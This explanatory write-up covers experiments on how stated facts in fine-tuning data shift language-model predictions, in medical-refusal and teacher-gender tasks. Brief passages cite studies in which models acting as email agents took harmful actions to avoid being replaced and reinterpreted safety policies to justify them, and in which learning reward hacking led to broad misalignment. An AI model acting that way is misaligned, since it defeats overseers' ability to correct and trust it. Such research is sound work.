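# How much stated facts in fine-tuning data change a language model's predictions

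## How the effect of a stated fact on predictions is measured

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Some of that text states facts about the world, while much of the rest just shows what a certain kind of document looks like, such as a weather report, a news story, or a reply to a customer. The stated facts usually agree with the example documents. When they disagree, it isn't obvious which will shape what the model writes. Researchers have tried to find out by adding plain statements to a model's training data and measuring how much its later predictions change.

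*Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) introduces the problem with the example of asking a model to write BBC weather reports for London in 2050. The model has learned from real BBC reports up to 2023, and it could reproduce their temperatures, with the same average and spread. But its training text also included scientific papers, which look nothing like weather reports, with sentences like "global temperatures will increase by 1°C by 2050". If the model uses that information, its reports for 2050 will keep the BBC format but give higher temperatures.

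Asking an existing model about the climate can't show how much statements about climate change affected its predictions. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked several models how much July temperatures had changed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024 at points across the world's land. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C of warming, close to the true 1.05 °C, but its answers for individual places had almost no correlation with the actual changes there. A smaller model, Mistral-small-3.1, gave roughly 0.8 °C nearly everywhere. These results are roughly what one would expect from models that had learned the general statement that the climate has warmed but had little local information. However, we can't tell how much of the 0.96 °C comes from statements about climate change, because nobody has a second GPT-5 trained on the same text without them.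 Meinke and Evans built small versions of the problem in which they could train models both with and without the relevant statements.

### Fine-tuning and next-token probabilities

Training a large model from scratch is far too expensive to do twice for every question, so these experiments use fine-tuning. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define fine-tuning in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, as taking a fully pretrained model and running additional training passes on some new data. Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same procedure. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

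The model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, with the vocabulary cut to four words, the logits after the text "So long and thanks for" are 1.2 for "all" and 0.9 for "the", which become probabilities of 44% and 33%. Both words are divided by the same total, so the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The natural logarithm of 0.44/0.33 is about 0.3, which is 1.2 minus 0.9.

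Researchers can measure a model's prediction with little computation by giving it a prompt and comparing the probabilities of two candidate next tokens. Meinke and Evans compared "Sure" with "Sorry" after a question to a chat assistant, "Female" with "Male" at the start of a teacher's profile, and "Sun" with "Rain" at the start of a weather report. This method also detects shifts too small to notice in the model's writing. Distinguishing a 1% chance from a 1.8% chance by counting sampled answers would take a few thousand samples from each model.

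This measure uses one token to represent a whole answer, but a reply that opens with "Sure" could still give no advice. Meinke and Evans reduced this problem by starting every piece of advice in the training data with "Sure" and every refusal with "Sorry". They note that these were usually the model's two most likely tokens.

### Descriptions and demonstrations

A *description* is a sentence in the training data that states a fact or rule without showing an example of it, such as "Almost all teachers in Italy are women". A *demonstration* is a training example that shows the model an output to imitate, such as a finished profile of a teacher from Spain, a complete weather report or a polite refusal. In Meinke and Evans's data, a demonstration pairs a prompt with a completion, while a description has an empty prompt and so never appears in the format the researchers use for testing.

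Other researchers make the same distinction, sometimes using the terms "declarative" and "procedural". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), an experiment on reducing misaligned behaviour, used two sets of generated documents about the same unsafe conduct by an AI assistant. The declarative set consisted of abstracts, explainers and incident notes that described the conduct without quoting it, and a rewriting step kept them free of demonstrations. The procedural documents consistently reduced misalignment more, though the declarative ones could still reduce it. Keeping the two types separate takes effort because a naturally written explainer tends to quote examples.

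The most important feature of Meinke and Evans's design is which items (countries, months, body parts) have demonstrations. An *unrealized description* is about an item that has no demonstrations in the training data. For example, if the data contain profiles of teachers from France and Spain but none from Italy, a sentence about teachers in Italy is unrealized. The sentence can conflict with the pattern in the demonstrations, where most European teachers are men, but it doesn't contradict any single demonstration. When the model makes a prediction for Italy, it can extend the pattern or follow the sentence.

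A *realized description* is about an item that also has demonstrations, and the demonstrations agree with the description. Meinke and Evans added realized descriptions to some training sets because a model that learns to use them to predict the demonstrations might also rely more on descriptions without demonstrations.

If the sentence about Italy changes the model's profiles of Italian teachers, this is *out-of-context reasoning*, which means using information that was learned in training and does not appear in the prompt, without writing out the reasoning. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues first defined the idea in *Taken out of context* (2023). They trained models on statements such as "Latent AI makes Pangolin" and "Pangolin answers in German", then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The correct reply is in German, but the prompt mentions neither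 Pangolin nor German, and the training data contain no examples of Pangolin's replies. In a simpler version, where the prompt names the chatbot, GPT-3 scored about 0% when the training set repeated each description word for word, but succeeded when the set contained many paraphrases. Meinke and Evans therefore phrased each of their facts in about 200 ways.

The reasoning might happen while the model computes its answer, or during training, as the weights change. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, counts both as out-of-context reasoning and gives an example that needs no fine-tuning. Asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, a model may answer "Camilo José Cela" straight away, presumably by combining two facts internally. Evans concedes that researchers often can't be sure whether the model reasoned or just memorized the answer.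 Berglund and colleagues' chatbots were an easier test in one respect, because nothing in the training data conflicted with the descriptions. The experiments on Italy and the like add that conflict.

### Comparing two models

An experimenter chooses some items at random, leaves them out of the demonstrations, and fine-tunes two copies of a model. One copy is trained on the remaining demonstrations alone, and the other on the same demonstrations plus descriptions of the left-out items. The experimenter then gives both copies prompts about those items and compares the probabilities.

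Meinke and Evans call the resulting quantity the *direction-adjusted effect* (DAE):

    DAE(i, x, M) = s(i, x) × ( ln[ p_M(y₊|x) / p_M(y₋|x) ] − ln[ p_D(y₊|x) / p_D(y₋|x) ] )

The symbols are as follows:

- *i* is the number of the training run, since the researchers repeat the whole procedure with different left-out items.
- *x* is the item in the prompt, such as Italy.
- *y₊* and *y₋* are the two opposite outcomes, such as "Female" and "Male".
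- *D* is the model trained only on demonstrations, and *M* is the model trained on demonstrations plus descriptions.
- *p_M(y₊|x)* is the probability that model *M* gives to *y₊* when the prompt is about *x*, and likewise for the others.
- *s(i, x)* is +1 if the descriptions of *x* in that run point towards *y₊*, −1 if they point towards *y₋*, and 0 if *x* has no unrealized descriptions.

Each logarithm is a *log odds*, the natural logarithm of one outcome's probability divided by the other's. This treats the two outcomes as the only ones possible, which is nearly true when their tokens have almost all the probability. Log odds are measured in *nats*, and a shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

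For example, suppose model *D* gives a teacher from Italy a 20% chance of being a woman, and model *M*, trained on sentences about Italy's female teachers, gives 31%. The log odds rise from −1.39 to −0.80, so the DAE is about 0.59. Suppose *M* was also trained on sentences describing nearly all teachers in Kenya as men, and the probability that a teacher there is a woman falls from 80% to 69%. The log odds fall by 0.59, but *s* is −1, so the DAE is again +0.59. A positive DAE always means that the prediction moved in the direction the description implied.

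The sign also helps keep a general drift towards one answer from affecting the average. Adding hundreds of sentences to a small training set might cause such a drift, whatever the sentences mean. Meinke and Evans therefore balanced each run, with as many descriptions favouring one answer as the other. If the only effect were a uniform drift of 0.3 nats towards "Female", half of the DAEs would be 0.3 and the rest -0.3, so the average would be zero.

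Even with balancing, the measured effect could come from word association. A sentence that puts "Italy" near "female" could make "Female" more likely after "Italy" regardless of what the sentence means. To partly guard against this, Meinke and Evans wrote about half of the paraphrases in the negative ("There are scarcely any male teachers present in Italy"), and they ran further checks on the teacher profiles.

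The reported means are best read as averages per item, because the printed formula contains a slip. It adds up the DAEs of all the items in a run and then averages over runs, whereas the text describes averaging over the prompts in each run and treating each average as one data point. In the experiment on medical questions, each run had eight left-out items, so under the printed formula the reported mean of 0.58 nats would come to only about 0.07 per item. Meinke and Evans interpret the 0.58 as the change in the gap between "Sure" and "Sorry", which only makes sense for an average.

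### From nats to probabilities

One reason to report log odds rather than percentages is that evidence adds up in log odds. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the log odds before plus a term for the strength of the evidence, and that term is the same whatever the starting odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that language models behave roughly this way when examples accumulate in a prompt or when researchers change the model's internal activations. They measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to questions about a persona, and a statistical model that added both influences in log odds predicted unseen results with a correlation of 0.98. They did not change any weights, so this is only suggestive for fine-tuning.

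Few people have a feel for nats, but a shift in nats can be converted into a change in probability. Multiplying the starting odds by *e* to the power of the shift gives the new odds, which can then be turned back into a probability. For example, a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. A shift of 0.58 nats multiplies those odds by 1.79, giving 0.446, which is a probability of 0.446/1.446, or about 31%.

The table does this for three averages that Meinke and Evans report: 0.34 nats for weather reports, 0.58 for medical questions and 1.46 for teacher profiles. The teacher-profile average is the largest effect that unrealized descriptions alone had in their main comparison of models.

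| Starting probability | After 0.34 nats | After 0.58 nats | After 1.46 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 26% | 31% | 52% |
| 50% | 58% | 64% | 81% |

A move from 1% to 3% takes about 1.1 nats, so Meinke and Evans overstate a change of 0.58 nats when they equate it with that move.

The table also assumes that every item started from the same point and moved by the average amount. Real items differ, so the entries show the rough size of the effect, not what happened to any particular country or month.

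### What "small" can mean

Meinke and Evans call their effects small, and the word can mean different things here.

The size of a shift in nats does not depend on the starting probability. A witness who is right 90% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, supplies ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence. A shift of 0.58 nats is equivalent to the evidence from a witness who is right about 64% of the time. By this standard, a couple of hundred paraphrases of a flat assertion had a surprisingly small effect.

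The same 0.58 nats adds 0.8 percentage points to a 1% chance and 14 points to a 50% chance. So an assistant that nearly always refuses will still nearly always refuse, while a forecast near 50% will change noticeably.

The effect can also be small as a share of the distance to the stated fact. Meinke and Evans take "almost all teachers are women" to mean a probability of roughly 90%. A model that starts at 20% would have to move 70 points, or 3.6 nats, to follow the description fully. A shift of 0.58 nats covers about 16% of the distance in points. A shift of 1.46 nats covers about 45%, which is not small in percentage points but still leaves the model closer to an even split than to the stated majority. This measure needs a target, and not every description supplies one. An instruction to answer questions about ears implies a probability near 100%, where the log odds grow without limit,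 so only the distance in points makes sense.

Another way to measure the effect of a statement is to count the extra demonstrations that would lower the prediction error by as much. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), Nguyen, Jiang and Kong call this number the worth of a description placed in a prompt. For an ideal Bayesian learner on a simple regression task with five unknowns, a very specific description that certainly applies is worth about 106 demonstrations before the learner has seen any. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description is about some other task, its worth drops to about 4.7. Meinke and Evans's results can't be converted into this unit because they did not vary the number of demonstrations. But the calculation gives a reason not to read every small shift in predictions as a failure to learn, since even an ideal learner should shift its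 predictions only so far in response to a statement that might not apply.

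## Medical questions: statements against examples of refusal

In their first experiment, Meinke and Evans trained Llama-2 7B Chat, a small Meta model with 7 billion weights, to refuse medical questions and answer questions about everyday objects. They tested whether including statements such as "Bots should always be ready to give answers about toes" in the fine-tuning data made the model more willing to discuss toes, when none of the examples of refusing or answering mentioned them.

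### The training data

The experiment uses 16 body parts, such as the ear and hip, and 16 objects, such as lamps and shoes. GPT-4 wrote questions about problems with each of them, such as "How can I deal with an ear that's infected?" and "How can I deal with a chair that's broken?" Both categories use the same question templates, so the fine-tuned model has to respond based on the topic. In the demonstrations, a question about a body part gets a one-sentence refusal starting with "Sorry", and a question about an object gets a sentence of advice starting with "Sure".

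For each run, Meinke and Evans picked four body parts and four objects at random and left them out of the demonstrations, leaving 24 demonstrations, one for each remaining item. They also had GPT-4 write 200 phrasings of the rule that chatbots should answer questions about a topic and 200 of the rule that they should refuse. They then filled in the names of the eight held-out items. If every item got all 200 phrasings, as the paper implies, the full training set had about 1,600 descriptions and 24 demonstrations. But the demonstrations had the advantage of being in the same chat format as the test questions.

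In each category, the descriptions called for answering questions about two of the held-out items and refusing questions about the other two. This balance controls for a general drift towards one answer and for drifts that differ between categories. For example, training on 1,600 extra sentences might make the model less confident overall, so that "Sure" became more likely for every body part and less likely for every object. Such changes cancel out in the average because each category is evenly split.

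The balancing also means that only half of the descriptions conflict with the demonstrations. The other half reinforce them. For example, a rule that chatbots should refuse questions about ankles agrees with the refusals for other body parts, and a rule that they should answer questions about lamps agrees with the advice on other objects. Meinke and Evans give one average for all eight items, which doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of description. They say the statements systematically increase the chance of medical advice, but only two of the eight items in each run test this directly.

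The researchers trained each model for one epoch (a single pass through the data), adjusting all of its weights. They repeated the procedure 20 times with newly drawn items. The training questions all came from one template, while the test questions used that template and two others to check that the results did not depend on exact wording.

### What the models learned

Before measuring the effect of the descriptions, Meinke and Evans checked that the models trained only on demonstrations had learned the pattern. On held-out items, these models favoured the right word out of "Sorry" and "Sure" 95% of the time on average. The median probability of "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts.

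The 12 refusals in the demonstrations were probably not the only reason for that 1%. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, lists medical advice as one kind of "unqualified advice" that the model's safety training covered, but Meta's guidelines asked for replies that explained the risks and added information where possible, which is different from a flat refusal. So the model may have already been cautious about medical questions and learned the "Sorry" format from the demonstrations. Meinke and Evans give no figures for the model before fine-tuning that would separate the two influences.

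Adding unrealized descriptions moved the log odds in the stated direction by an average of 0.58 nats (95% confidence interval ±0.36). Adding realized descriptions as well gave 0.42 ± 0.36. The table converts these shifts into probabilities, starting from the two medians. The object column is for an object that the descriptions say to refuse, so "Sure" becomes less likely.

| Descriptions added | Shift in nats | "Sure" for a body part, from 1% | "Sure" for an object, from 89% |
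|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealized only, low end | 0.22 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Unrealized only, average | 0.58 | 1.8% | 82% |
| Unrealized only, high end | 0.94 | 2.5% | 76% |
| Unrealized and realized, low end | 0.06 | 1.1% | 88% |
| Unrealized and realized, average | 0.42 | 1.5% | 84% |
| Unrealized and realized, high end | 0.78 | 2.2% | 79% |

These shifts are small compared with the difference the model had learned between the two categories. Going from 1% to 89% is a shift of about 6.7 nats, so a description would need more than ten times the average effect here to make the model treat toes like a lamp.

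The intervals are wide because the runs differed a lot. The first interval implies that the averages of individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.77 nats, which is larger than the mean. Meinke and Evans also used a sign test, which ignores the size of each run's effect and calculates how likely at least that many positive results would be if positive and negative were equally likely. They report p-values of 0.1% for unrealized descriptions alone and 2.1% with realized ones added. A one-sided test gives these values when 17 and 15 of the 20 runs are positive. It is therefore fairly clear that the descriptions had some effect in the stated direction, but its size could easily be half or one and a half times the reported average.

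Meinke and Evans expected the realized descriptions to strengthen the effect. The average was 0.16 nats lower with them, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that realized descriptions helped or hurt.

### Does 1% become 3%?

Meinke and Evans equate the average shift with a move from 1% to 3%, but the table shows that even a shift at the top of the confidence interval would raise 1% to only about 2.5%.

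Rounding may explain the discrepancy. If the starting probability was between about 1.42% and 1.5%, it rounds to 1%, and a shift of 0.58 nats raises it to just over 2.5%, which rounds to 3%. In that case, the actual increase is a little over one percentage point, about half the two-point difference between the rounded figures.

The descriptions would hardly change how often the model gives medical advice. Suppose users ask it 1,000 questions about body parts that the descriptions say it should discuss, and the model draws its first word at random according to the probabilities. It would say "Sure" about 10 times without the descriptions and about 18 times with them. If it always chose the most likely word, it would refuse every time, with or without the descriptions. Raising the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 50% takes about 4.6 nats, roughly eight times the average effect. Meinke and Evans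 call the effect very weak and say it would have little practical consequence.

But the average could hide an uneven effect. If the descriptions moved one of the eight items by 4.6 nats and didn't affect the other seven, the average would still be close to 0.58. The model might then give advice about toes half the time and still refuse nearly every question about ankles. Nothing in the results suggests this happened, but ruling it out would require results for individual items.

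### Judging a reply by its first word

The experiment measures only how a reply starts. This is a reasonable shortcut for refusals, because chat models tend to phrase them in similar ways. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing chat agents, examined Llama-3 8B Instruct, a later Meta model. The model gave "I" an average probability of 95% as the first token of its replies to harmful requests. Its first tokens varied much more for harmless requests.

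In other settings, the first token poorly predicts the model's written reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice opinion questions to Llama-2 7B Chat, the model Meinke and Evans used. The option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option chosen in the written reply in up to 66% of cases. Refusals caused many of these mismatches. The medical experiment should have far fewer, because its fine-tuning taught the model to start with "Sure" or "Sorry", whereas Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune the models they tested.

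When Meinke and Evans gave the larger Llama-2 70B Chat a sample question ending in "Answer: C", C was the answer about 85% of the time by the first-token measure, but the written answers were more evenly spread. So an input can change the first-token probabilities much more than it changes the answers. In the medical experiment, no demonstration shows what should follow "Sure" when the question is about a body part. The model might then explain the risks, as Meta had trained it to do, without giving the advice. Meinke and Evans note that they could have used another language model to classify the full replies, but they chose the simpler measure.

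One advantage of using "Sure" and "Sorry" is that neither word appears in the sample descriptions, which talk about answering and refusing. To predict "Sorry" for a question about ankles, a model has to connect a rule about refusing with the way a refusal starts, and can't just repeat a word it has seen near "ankles".

The experiment used only Llama-2 7B Chat, and all 20 runs used the same 32 items and question templates. The confidence intervals therefore cover variation from which items were left out and from differences in training between runs, but not variation from using another model or another kind of request.

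### A rule rather than a fact

"Chat bots should never answer questions about ankles" is a rule, while "Chatbots never answer questions about ankles" would be a claim of fact. The difference affects how we should judge a small shift in the model's predictions. Someone who reads that chatbots should discuss toes has learned little about whether a particular chatbot will, especially after seeing it refuse questions about 12 other body parts. A small shift may therefore be quite reasonable if the model treats the sentence as evidence. But a chat model might well treat it as an instruction, in which case a small shift means the model mostly failed to follow the instruction.

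Rules in training documents can have large effects when the demonstrations agree with them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an assistant should behave, and then on conversations that showed this behaviour. They tested the models as company email agents that could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Training on both reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 68% to 5%. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much.

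Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases when the documents only stated rules, but in 2% when they also explained the reasons. The descriptions in the medical experiment are single sentences, apparently with no reasons, and half of them contradict the demonstrations, so their small effect doesn't show that written rules are weak in general.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares stated preferences with beliefs. Fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations influenced models' behaviour in other tasks. Fine-tuning on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions, but not their behaviour in other tasks. The preferences came in conversations and the beliefs in documents, so the difference could be due to the format rather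 than to rules working better than facts. The medical descriptions resemble the preferences in content and the documents in format, so it is hard to say which result should apply to them.

Refusals may also be hard to change because the model has already learned them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) as acceptable, then on tasks with such flaws. The models described reward hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably steer a model by adding new associations but do not easily override old ones. To make the model answer questions about toes, a description has to override an old association, since the demonstrations, and perhaps Meta's safety training, link body parts with refusals.

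The fictional chatbots that Berglund and colleagues described to their models had no established behaviour to override. Even so, the largest GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on paraphrased descriptions without demonstrations, performed the described tasks only 17% of the time, against about 2% before fine-tuning. The models recalled the descriptions much more easily, and with enough data even the smallest did so about as well as possible. Meinke and Evans report no recall test for the medical rules, so it is unclear whether Llama-2 7B Chat failed to learn them in a single pass through the data or learned them and still refused.

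## Teachers by country: stated gender majorities against a regional pattern

The second experiment uses claims of fact instead of rules. Meinke and Evans trained models to write short profiles of invented teachers, whose gender depended mostly on their continent. They then added sentences describing a few countries as having almost all female or almost all male teachers. The task doesn't need a chat model, so they could run it on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and the non-chat version of Llama-2. It also avoids a problem with the medical questions, which Meta's safety training may already have made the model reluctant to answer.

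Meinke and Evans were also concerned with fairness. A model that screens job applications will sometimes process the first application from someone with a particular background. Its assessment could be based on similar applicants in its fine-tuning data, or on general statements about people with that background in its pretraining data.

### The profiles and the descriptions

Each demonstration has a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:" and a completion that gives the teacher's gender, name and age, followed by a sentence about their teaching. To make 300 demonstrations, the researchers repeatedly picked Europe or Africa at random, then a country on that continent, then a gender. A European teacher had an 80% chance of being a man and an African teacher a 20% chance. GPT-4 wrote the rest of each demonstration. With roughly 50 countries on each continent, each country had only about three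 demonstrations, too few to show its gender ratio, so a model could learn only the pattern by continent.

In each run, six countries, two each in Europe, Africa and Asia, had descriptions but no profiles. GPT-4 wrote 100 phrasings of the claim that almost all teachers in a country are men and 100 of the claim that almost none are women. It then swapped the genders to produce 200 phrasings for a female majority. On each continent, the descriptions stated a female majority for one country and a male majority for the other.

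So only two of the six countries were exceptions to a regional pattern. Suppose most of the European teachers in the profiles are men, and the descriptions state that most teachers are women in Italy and men in Norway. Only the description of Italy contradicts the European pattern. Likewise, only one of the two African countries is an exception. The profiles include no Asian teachers, so there is no Asian pattern to contradict.

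Meinke and Evans ran four versions of each selection of countries. They swapped which countries had female majorities, and they swapped the continents, so that most European teachers in the profiles were women and most African teachers were men. The balance within each run cancels only drifts shared by a continent's two countries. Swapping the female majorities also cancels drifts specific to one country, which could arise if training on any sentences about Italian teachers brought back something the model had learned about them in pretraining.

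Most of the results come from eight runs per model, which is consistent with two selections of six countries in four versions each. If so, each average covers only about a dozen countries, and a different dozen might give a somewhat different figure.

### The main effect

Models trained only on the profiles roughly reproduced the 80/20 split for European and African countries they had not seen, so they had learned the regional pattern. Adding unrealized descriptions moved the log odds in the stated direction by an average of 0.52 nats in the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion weights) and 1.46 nats in Llama-2 7B. When the training data also contained realized descriptions, the averages rose slightly, to 0.64 and 1.61. The average was positive in all six models of the main comparison and in a newer GPT-3 model that Meinke and Evans tested separately.

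The larger effect in Llama-2 7B may have little to do with the model itself. Meinke and Evans chose their own training settings for it, including four passes through the data, but had to fine-tune GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. The GPT-3 figure is also quite uncertain. In a separate comparison, they report an average of 0.69 ± 0.24 for four runs of the same GPT-3 model. If those are four of the original eight, the other four averaged about 0.35.

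In a European country where most teachers are women according to the descriptions, a model that followed the profiles would give a teacher a 20% chance of being a woman. Reaching the roughly 90% that the descriptions imply would require a shift of about 3.6 nats in log-odds.

| | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in nats | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Share of the 3.6 nats | 15% | 41% |
| Probability after the shift, starting from 20% | 30% | 52% |

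This calculation is only an illustration, because the direction-adjusted effect (DAE) averages over all six countries, and in some of them the model started closer to 90%. Where the description agrees with the regional pattern, the model starts near 80% and needs only 0.8 nats to reach 90%. For the Asian countries, the starting point cancels out between the version that states a female majority and the version that states a male one, which leaves an average distance of 2.2 nats (the log odds of 90%). A model that moved to exactly 90% in every country would therefore have an average DAE of 2.2 nats, not 3.6. By that measure, GPT-3 moved about 24% of the way and Llama-2 7B about two-thirds, so Llama-2 7B's response to the descriptions was not obviously small.

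The average doesn't show how much of the movement happened in the countries where the descriptions and the profiles conflict. GPT-3's 0.52 nats could come entirely from the other countries. Meinke and Evans therefore also chart the probability of the described gender in only the countries where the two conflict. This probability is near 20% for models trained only on profiles, and adding descriptions raises it systematically. The charted probabilities may differ from the 30% and 52% in the table, which are based on the assumption that every country started at 20% and moved by the overall average.

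Training on descriptions might weaken the regional pattern, moving predictions everywhere towards an even split. This would affect the chart but not the DAE. If the pattern weakened from 20/80 to 30/70, the probability of the described gender in the conflicting countries would rise from 20% to 30%, even if the model had learned nothing about any particular country. In the DAE, the same change would count as +0.54 nats where the description conflicts with the pattern and −0.54 where it agrees, so it would cancel out.

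Llama-2 7B's average shift of 1.46 nats is large enough to remove most of the doubt about whether it departed from the regional pattern. Even if the model had reached 90% in all the other countries, its predictions in the conflicting ones would have had to move by about 1.4 nats, from 20% to around 50%, to produce that average. They could have moved less if the model went above 90% in the other countries. Separate averages for the conflicting and agreeing countries would be needed to know how much GPT-3 departed from the pattern.

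### Did the models just match words?

A model could move in the right direction just by learning that "Italy" and "female" tend to appear together. About half of the descriptions are phrased negatively, which partly guards against this. If the model learned only which words appear together, negative sentences such as "There are scarcely any male teachers present in Italy" would push it towards "Male", positive ones would push it towards "Female", and the average effect would be close to zero.

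Models sometimes ignore negation in this way. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", with ten phrasings of each. The models then gave the right city almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is". They had learned that the two names went together, but little about how the places were related.

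The balance in the teacher descriptions is good evidence against pure word matching, but it doesn't rule it out. Meinke and Evans describe the balance as rough, and it concerns how often words for each gender appear, not their order. Order matters because training adjusts the probability of each word given the words before it, so a sentence with "female" after "Italy" has a different effect from one with "male" before "Italy". The paper's positive examples name the country first, as in "In Italy, the overwhelming majority of educators are male", and its one negative example names it last. If most of the 200 phrasings were like these, words for the stated gender would follow "Italy" more often than words for the other gender, and a model that only matched words could still show a positive effect.

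In four more tests, Meinke and Evans changed the place names or the gender words so that simple matching should fail. The table gives the average DAE in nats for the same two models. An asterisk marks figures from four runs instead of eight.

| Test | GPT-3, unrealized only | GPT-3, with realized | Llama-2 7B, unrealized only | Llama-2 7B, with realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.52 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 1.61 |
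| Prompts name the capital city | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.45* | 0.48* |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 0.38 | 1.06* | 1.20* |
| Profiles give the name before the gender | not run | not run | 0.87* | 0.79* |

Every figure is positive but smaller than in the main comparison. Meinke and Evans report that nearly all of the main comparison's results across six models are statistically significant at the 5% level. They call the results clearly significant when the descriptions name only cities, but only "mostly" significant when the descriptions omit "male" and "female", so at least one result in the latter test is not significant. The lowest figure in that test is 0.02 nats, for the smallest GPT-3 model, which is practically no effect.

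Of the results for the two models in the table, 0.22 looks the least certain. If the runs in that test varied as much as the four GPT-3 runs with the ±0.24 interval, eight runs would give an interval of about ±0.17, which barely excludes zero.

### Cities in place of countries

For the capital-city test, Meinke and Evans used the models from the main comparison and changed only the prompt, for example from "Teacher from Italy:" to "Teacher from Rome:". The models had not been trained on profiles that started with a city, but they still produced profiles in the usual format. GPT-3's shift was 60% as large as with countries, and Llama-2 7B's was about a quarter as large.

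If almost all teachers in a country are women, then almost all teachers in its capital probably are too. A model that reasoned well from the descriptions should shift nearly as much for Rome as for Italy. The drop in Llama-2 7B suggests that most of its 1.46-nat shift depended on seeing the country's name.

The model may still have learned the fact about Italy, rather than only matching words, and failed to apply it to Rome when it had to produce a gender immediately. The teacher experiment measures the probability of the first word, so a model can't first write down that Rome is in Italy. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) argues that letting models think before they answer is a more flexible way to help them draw conclusions from what they learned in training than adding extra material to the training data.

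Meinke and Evans also tested the opposite direction. They trained new models on descriptions that named only cities, choosing one of the country's four or five largest at random for each sentence, and then used prompts that named the country. The shifts were 0.22 nats for GPT-3 and 0.45 for Llama-2 7B. They concede that statements about cities don't logically determine the figure for a whole country, although they think the inference is reasonable. A careful reader should change their estimate less here than in the main comparison, because most Italian teachers don't work in the five largest cities.

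Both tests show that the effect doesn't require the same place name in the descriptions and the prompt, but it is less clear whether the models reasoned from one place to the other. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Training that raises the probability of "Female" after "Italy" will therefore probably raise it a little after "Rome" as well, even if the model doesn't reason from the fact that Rome is in Italy.

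This kind of association isn't always a mistake. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) argues that a model has to guess when a fact is missing from its training data, and that a good model should make an educated guess, which may rely on words that tend to occur together. The gender of a teacher in Rome is one such missing fact. Here, a loose association between Rome and Italy and a proper inference from one to the other lead to the same prediction, so we can't tell from the prediction which of them the model used.

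### Changing the gender words

In the main comparison, some descriptions contain the same words that the researchers measure. In another test, Meinke and Evans replaced "male" and "female" in the descriptions with words such as "men" and "women", so that "Male" and "Female" never appeared alongside the name of a described country. The shift was still about two-thirds of its original size in GPT-3 and nearly three-quarters in Llama-2 7B, so repetition of the exact words explains at most a modest part of the effect.

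But a model is likely to represent "women" and "female" in similar ways, so descriptions in which "women" often follows "Italy" could raise the probability of "Female". The test also keeps the same word order, so the balance between positive and negative phrasings remains incomplete.

For the remaining test, Meinke and Evans changed the profiles instead, putting the teacher's name before the gender so that the model had to choose a name first. Most names indicate a gender, so choosing "Juan" or "Maria" largely decides the gender before the model reaches "Male" or "Female". A link between "Italy" and the word "Female" wouldn't be enough to produce more women's names.

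The researchers could no longer read the predicted gender from the probabilities of the first word, so they had the models write 1,000 profiles for each country and counted the genders with a simple program. This would have been too expensive with GPT-3, so they used only Llama-2 7B. The average shift was 0.87 nats, about 60% of the effect in the main comparison. The paper is inconsistent about how many training runs produced this figure. The text reports one run with 12 described countries, but the results table lists four runs.

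The models trained with descriptions sometimes recited a description instead of writing a profile. Meinke and Evans discarded those outputs and still found a gender in more than 90% of the samples. The recitations show that Llama-2 7B had memorized at least some of the descriptions, so a failure to store the text can't explain a small shift in the profiles for those descriptions.

The average of 0.87 depends heavily on how the researchers handled extreme results. For some countries, the models produced only men or only women, which makes the log odds infinite, so Meinke and Evans capped the probabilities at 99.9%, or 6.9 nats. A country that went from 80% women to 100% would count as a shift of 5.5 nats, although the probability rose by only 20 percentage points. Two such countries out of 12 would produce an average of 0.92 even if nothing changed in the other ten. Extreme results in the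 wrong direction would lower the average just as sharply. The test gives reasonable evidence that the descriptions affected the choice of names, but the size of the effect isn't really comparable with the other figures.

### What word matching can still explain

Meinke and Evans call the combined results strong evidence that the models had internalized the descriptions. The results make it very unlikely that the effect comes only from repeating a word that appeared near the country's name, because the models also shifted when the descriptions didn't contain the country's name and when they didn't contain "male" or "female".

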